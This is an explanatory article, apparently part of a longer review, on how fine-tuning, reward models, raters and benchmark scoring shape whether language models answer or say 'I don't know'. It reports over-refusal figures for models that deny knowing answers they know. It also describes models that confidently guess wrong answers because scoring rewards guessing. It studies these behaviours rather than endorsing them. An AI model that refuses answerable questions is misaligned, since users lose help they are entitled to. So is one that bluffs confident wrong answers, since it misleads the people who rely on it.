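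Training makes many copies of the model with small random changes, scores each copy on both kinds of question, and shifts the model towards the copies that did best. Each copy is scored against its own current answers, so no one has to list the gaps in advance.

The paper measures success with a statistic from psychology:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

$H$ is the share of "Yes" replies on questions the model gets right, and $F$ is the share on questions it gets wrong. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A model scores zero if it is equally likely to say "Yes" when it is right and when it is wrong, regardless of how often it says "Yes" overall.

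For Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, $d'$ rose from 0.29 to 1.02. Calculated from the published percentages, $H$ rose from 23% to 71% and $F$ from 15% to 31%. Before training, the model marked most of its correct answers as unknown. After training, it marked far more of them as known, along with more of its wrong answers.

Fine-tuning also changed how the model responded to a prompt it hadn't seen in training, which asked it to answer or say "I don't know". It chose appropriately between the two on 78% of questions, up from 60%. The larger Qwen2.5 7B improved less, from 60% to 67%.

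### Measuring over-refusal

Zhang and colleagues' replacement version abstained at least 97% of the time on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as how long an invented animal lives. But OpenLLaMA-3B, trained the same way, also abstained on 94% of ordinary exam questions, so the abstention rate on unanswerable questions is hard to interpret without the rate on answerable ones.

Two common measures of over-refusal can give very different impressions. One is the share of a model's claims not to know an answer that are mistaken. The other is the share of questions the model could have answered on which it claims not to know. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* reports the first for several models on trivia questions, and the second can be calculated from its other figures.

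| Model | Says it doesn't know | Share of those denials that are mistaken | Share of questions it gets right that it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 7% | 54% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 77% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 82% | 33% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 49% | 31% | 29% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores very badly on the share of its denials that were mistaken, largely because it got 93% of the questions right, which left few it could correctly deny knowing. Training hardly changed this share for the small model, although the model went from denying knowledge of 77% of the answers it knew to 29%. The commercial models have since been replaced by newer ones, and answering "No" to "do you know this?" isn't quite the same as declining to answer.

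Nguyen and colleagues tested ten post-trained models and found that they answered 29.6% of the unanswerable questions and abstained on 32.0% of the answerable ones. The second figure probably overstates over-refusal, because questions counted as answerable if they had an answer, even when the model didn't know it. A model that correctly abstained for lack of knowledge was therefore still marked wrong.

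These models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, but size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues cite several large evaluations, including *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), in which even leading models failed to abstain reliably on questions that, for example, asked about unknown future events or rested on false premises. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning consistently fixed this.

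### Labels that go out of date

"I don't know where Blaine Willenborg was born" may be true of a model when someone tests it and false a month later. If the model has learned the birthplace by then, training it on that sentence teaches it to falsely claim ignorance.

Suppose a model can answer 40 questions out of 100, so the other 60 get "I don't know" as the training answer. Its successor can answer the same 40 and 20 more. If the developer reuses the old examples, 20 of the 60 "I don't know" answers are wrong for the new model, and fine-tuning on them teaches it to decline questions it can answer.

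Labels can go out of date even during a single round of fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-13B correctly answered 42% of Zhang and colleagues' factual questions in the categories used for training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 67%. The model can't have learned so many separate facts from the examples, so it had probably become better at producing facts it already had, or had learned which answers are common in each category. Labels based on the untrained model's failures therefore treated many questions as unanswerable that the model could have answered after ordinary fine-tuning. This may partly explain why relabelling led to so many fewer right answers.

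Fine-tuning can also make a model lose facts it knew. When Gekhman and colleagues trained copies of a model for 50 passes on facts it didn't know, the copies lost many answers that the original had always got right, so labeling those answers "known" would have been wrong for the copies.

Testing the model again and relabeling the data can correct stale labels, but this takes a lot of computing. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million answers to sort their data once. The 2026 method avoids stale labels during training by marking each copy against its current answers, but the model may still change afterwards.

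The 2026 paper also tested newly learned facts. A small Qwen model first learned answers about invented events, then trained on judging its own knowledge of ordinary trivia. Its $d'$ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, and the paper concludes that the model's self-reports had become linked to its new knowledge.

The other results look less impressive. After training, the model got 48.91% of these questions wrong, and its "Yes" or "No" matched its performance on 48.97%. A model that said "No" to every question would have matched on 48.91%. Given these numbers and a $d'$ above zero, the model can have said "Yes" to at most about 3% of questions. So it had learned about half of the new answers and denied knowing nearly all of them. Its rare "Yes" replies may have been well placed, but in use it would have severely over-refused on the facts it had learned most recently.

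### The commit-abstain circuit

If a model carries a signal that a question is unanswerable and answers anyway, strengthening the signal might help more than collecting new examples. Nguyen and colleagues tried this in the ten models. They started from the margin $\Delta$, the score of the best word for starting an answer minus the score of the best word for starting an abstention. The margin is a sum of contributions from the model's components:

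$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $v_k$ is what component $k$ contributes, and $\kappa$ collects a few leftover terms. A positive total means the model will probably answer.

To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable dial on each one, from fully off to fully on. They set the dials to separate answerable from unanswerable questions as widely as possible, then applied pressure to turn every dial on in one run and off in another. Most dials moved with the pressure. The few components whose dials did not are part of what they call the commit-abstain circuit, typically about 5% of a model's components. Some of these promote answering and others promote abstention.

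They then multiplied the output of one group or the other by up to three. They also trained a small, separate program that uses the circuit's contributions to determine whether the model should answer.

| Change | Answers to unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Stronger abstention components | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Stronger answering components | 41.8% | 21.0% |
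| Decision by the separate program | about 24.5% | 12.7% |

(Nguyen and colleagues don't state the 24.5%. It follows from the program's overall accuracy of 81.4% if half the questions were answerable, which fits their other figures.)

Strengthening the abstention components cut false answers by a third, but abstentions on answerable questions rose by almost the same number of points. The two error rates added up to about 61% both before and after the change. The models abstained more often but did not get better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Even multiplying the abstention components' output by a thousand did not eliminate false answers, while multiplying the answering components' output by ten removed nearly all false abstentions.

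The separate program improved the decision, lowering both kinds of error. The choice of components mattered, because a program that read the same number of components from outside the circuit decided correctly about 69% of the time, no better than the models did on their own. But locating the circuit added only about two points over an existing method, which reads a model's internal numbers without looking for a circuit and reached about 79%. The separate program beat the models' own decisions by an average of 12 points on the question sets it had trained on, and by 7 points on two sets it hadn't.

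The program learned from questions that somebody had already sorted into answerable and unanswerable. To detect a made-up birthday, it would need questions sorted by whether the model itself can answer them correctly, and someone would first have to find that out.

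## Ratings, rewards and tests that favour a guess

After fine-tuning a model on examples, developers usually score its own replies and adjust it to produce more of the kind that score well, a method called reinforcement learning. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" can lose the habit at this stage. If an abstention scores no better than a wrong answer, guessing earns a higher average score, because some guesses are right.

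For open-ended requests, the scores often come from raters, people who compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a program that predicts the raters' choices, and use its scores to train the chatbot. Even a slight dislike of hedging among the raters can therefore teach the chatbot to hedge less.

### Raters and hedged answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models publicly available in 2023, from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. When the prompt contained only the question, 5% of replies included a phrase expressing certainty or uncertainty. When the researchers also asked the models to express how sure they were, about 65% of replies did, and confident phrases were more common than doubtful ones.

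Replies with a confident phrase, such as "I'm certain it's", were wrong 47% of the time on average, compared with 68% for replies with a doubtful phrase and the 75% expected from random guessing. The phrases therefore carried some information, but much less than readers assume. In a separate task, 25 people saw only the beginning of a reply and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on both confident openings and plain ones, such as "The answer is", about 90% of the time.

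All nine models are out of date, but the study also looked at when in training the confident manner appeared. Base models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families used more doubtful phrases than confident ones, as did a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on examples. The models trained on human ratings used more confident phrases than doubtful ones. The versions may have differed in other ways too, but the web seems an unlikely source of overconfidence that the base models, which were trained on web text, didn't show.

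Zhou and colleagues then examined public collections of ratings. Doubtful phrases appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters didn't favour confident wording. They may have mildly disfavoured doubt, or the hedged texts may have been worse in some other way.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed that ambiguity by keeping the answer fixed and adding only the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model should score a correct answer higher without the hedge and a wrong answer higher with it. All five reward models they tested scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

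Part of this bias was easy to remove. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal numbers over hedged answers and over plain ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents hedging. They then subtracted that direction from the internal numbers $\mathbf{h}$ for each new reply:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

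After this change, the reward models tended to score plain wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had ranked them wrongly. So they already had some information about their own reliability, which the general penalty on hedging had hidden.

Votes by ordinary users also favour confident replies, though only slightly. On Chatbot Arena, people compare replies from two models and vote for one. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge which reply in each pair showed more of various traits, then compared its judgements with the votes. On a scale from −1 to 1, making more confident statements scored 0.10, about the same as being more factually correct (0.11). Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. If every pair of replies had differed in these traits, voters would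 have chosen the more confident reply 55% of the time and the one that admitted more uncertainty 47.5% of the time. These are correlations, and voters may have been reacting to something else in the replies.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when an AI system refuses to answer. Their 599 participants each had 18 exchanges with a system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with hallucinations, and least with refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were infrequent.

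Refusing some questions also didn't lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that always answered. The questions came from TruthfulQA and had known answers, so participants could reasonably expect a capable system to answer them. They might be more forgiving when a system refuses a question it has no way to answer, such as the date of a stranger's birthday.

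### Why a test-taker should never leave a blank

When a question has one right answer, developers can score replies without raters. They usually give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining is never the best reply under this rule. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

They prove this for any set of beliefs about which answer is right. The proof assumes only that some available answer is correct, so at least one answer must have a chance above zero of being right. A well-informed model and an ignorant one therefore have the same incentive to answer every question.

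Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four well-known leaderboards to see how common this scoring is, and found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The ten included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, in which models correct computer programs.

The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So even on WildBench, a made-up answer can score higher than an honest "I don't know".

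Another of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports the calibration of a model's stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues don't consider this a substitute for penalising errors. A model that got every question wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues argue that leaderboard scores influence models indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, methods and the version to release. This is plausible, but the survey doesn't measure it.

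### Putting a price on errors

Taking marks off for wrong answers gives a test-taker a reason to abstain. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Let $t$ be the right-hand side, the confidence above which answering scores better on average than abstaining. Solving for the penalty gives $L = t/(1-t)$. If a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, $t = 0.75$ and the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$. At 80% confidence an answer scores $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ on average, and at 70% it scores $-0.2$. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same average score.

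Giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentive as giving 1, 0 and −3. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 converts the first set of scores into the second.

Penalties of this kind are an old idea, and the right size depends on the harm a wrong answer could do. An invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. A model can't work out the intended penalty from the question alone, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. For example, the prompt might specify that an abstention gets 75% credit, or that only correct answers count and the model should therefore make its best guess.

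### A check that abstains when two replies disagree

Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects whether a simple safeguard is worth using. With this safeguard, a model answers the same question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two replies are consistent. It gives the first reply if they are and abstains otherwise.

In February 2026 they ran this check with four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The figures for wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty, so they may be off by about a point.

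| Model | Right / wrong / abstained, model alone | Right / wrong / abstained, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check removed about 30 of GPT-5's 44 wrong answers per hundred questions, along with 7 right ones. Most people would accept that loss, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would show accuracy falling from 0.49 to 0.42. All four models lost accuracy this way.

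The results for GPT-5 under each kind of scoring show what changes when errors have a price and when the prompt states it.

| Scoring | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule not stated, errors cost nothing | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Rule not stated, errors cost 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Rule stated, errors cost nothing | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Rule stated, errors cost 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The rise from 0.50 to 0.51 shows that a second attempt helps a little, but it doesn't show that abstaining helps. When errors carry no penalty, the prompt rules out abstaining, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with one that picks the better of the two replies.

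The rows with a penalty are better evidence. The check helped GPT-5 whether or not the prompt stated the rule, so a penalty alone is enough to make the check worthwhile. Stating the rule raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18, which suggests that the model adjusted its answers to the penalty. But it didn't adjust them enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that abstained on every question would have beaten them.

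Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify how sure they want a chatbot to be, so tests with unstated rules are closer to ordinary use. Such tests could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained leaves no category for replies such as "I would guess". The researchers used default settings and didn't try to make the comparison between models fair. Since they didn't train a model, the experiment shows which scores would favour the check, but not how a model would turn out if its developers used those scores.

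### Rewarding "I don't know" during training

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) penalised wrong answers during training. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model was more than 50% sure.

Their training method has the model reply to the same question several times and compares each reply's reward, $r_i$, with the rest of the group:

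$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes replies with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model replies eight times to a question about an obscure birthday, with seven wrong dates and one "I don't know". The average reward is −0.875, so the abstention's reward is above average and training encourages it. If another question gets five right answers, two wrong ones and one abstention, the average is 0.375 and training discourages the abstention. Training encourages an abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, so nobody has to label in advance which questions the model can answer.

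If an abstention earned −1, like a wrong answer, all eight replies about the birthday would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. On easier questions, abstentions would earn less than right answers and no more than wrong ones.

Wei and colleagues trained two small chat models on factual questions from the CRAG dataset. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG's test questions when it had no documents to consult.

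| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" on unknown questions | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Reward of 1 for right, −1 for anything else | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Reward of 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The two rewarded versions started from the same model and differed only in the reward for an abstention. One never abstained, while the second abstained on nearly half the questions and got only about four fewer right per hundred. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a larger drop in right answers, from 30.6% to 24.9%, as its wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%.

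The Llama model also seems to have abstained on the right questions. On a set of hard questions that almost no version could answer, this time with retrieved documents in the prompt, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest. On school mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, it abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before. The version fine-tuned on relabelled examples over-refused, abstaining on 91.3% of the same problems.

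Changing the reward for an abstention moved the threshold for answering. With documents in the prompt, the same Llama model gave these results:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence above which answering pays | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best. But they scored each version by its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones, which also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the version trained with a half-point reward for abstaining scores higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much harm an error does, as the penalty formula implies.

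They also tried labelling questions in advance as known or unknown and rewarding abstention on the unknown ones. This didn't improve on the simple reward, and they attribute the failure to the labels going out of date during training.

Later work has varied the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that changing it to reduce wrong answers also reduces right ones, and that moderate rewards lower accuracy less in larger models. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for each question according to the model's several replies to it. This beat a fixed reward on 17 of the 31 sets of questions in AbstentionBench without lowering accuracy. That is only just over half, so a fixed reward is still a reasonable choice.

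### Current models

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) runs AA-Omniscience, a set of about 6,000 factual questions intended to measure what a model can recall without searching the web. Its main score gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the same values that Wei and colleagues used in training.

It also reports a "hallucination rate" with an unusual definition:

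$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{abstained}}$$

In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 88% of the questions it didn't get right, according to The Decoder. The figure for GPT-5.1 was 81%. Gemini 3 Pro got about 56% of all the questions right, so it got roughly 39% wrong and abstained on only 5%.

By October 2026 the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis list was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When that model didn't have the right answer, it abstained 96% of the time. If it got 56% right, like Gemini 3 Pro, it would be wrong on less than 2% of all questions and abstain on about 42%. Claude Opus 5.5 got 66% right in one of its stronger settings, so its errors and abstentions together made up 34%. Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, so comparisons with 2025 are approximate, but a fall from 88% to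 4% is far too large for a revision to explain.

A low rate doesn't make a model useful on its own. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, ranked first on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's list with a rate of 1%, presumably because it abstained on nearly everything. OpenAI notes that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can abstain on every question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence.

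Web search lets a model answer many questions it can't answer from memory. It doesn't help with facts that nobody has put online, such as a private person's birthday, so a model with search still needs to be able to abstain.

### Changing the habit without changing the corpus

A sentence in the prompt can be enough to stop a model from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to two OpenAI models, first without mentioning the scoring and then telling them to make their best guess.

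| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, it behaved almost exactly like the older o4-mini. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred, getting roughly 6 more right and 56 more wrong. Only about 10% of these extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had originally chosen to give, so it had abstained mostly where its guesses would have been wrong.

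OpenAI hasn't published enough about the two models to show that post-training caused the difference, and neither has Google about the improvement between Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. Wei and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because all their versions of Llama-3.1-8B had the same pretraining. It shows that a model can learn from a skewed corpus and still abstain on nearly half of a set of hard questions while keeping most of its right answers. The shortage of admissions of ignorance on the web therefore doesn't determine how often the finished model abstains.

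The shortage can still make the training harder. Reinforcement learning can only encourage replies that the model already produces sometimes. The Llama model abstained on about 15% of questions before Wei and colleagues began, because Meta had already trained it as a chat model. At that rate, about 73% of groups of eight replies contain at least one abstention. If a model abstained only once in a thousand replies, fewer than 1% of groups would contain one, and training would have almost no abstentions to reward. Developers can solve this by first fine-tuning the model on examples that say "I don't know", which they can write themselves. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* reports that this step can help a model abstain on more of the questions where it should, if developers apply it carefully.
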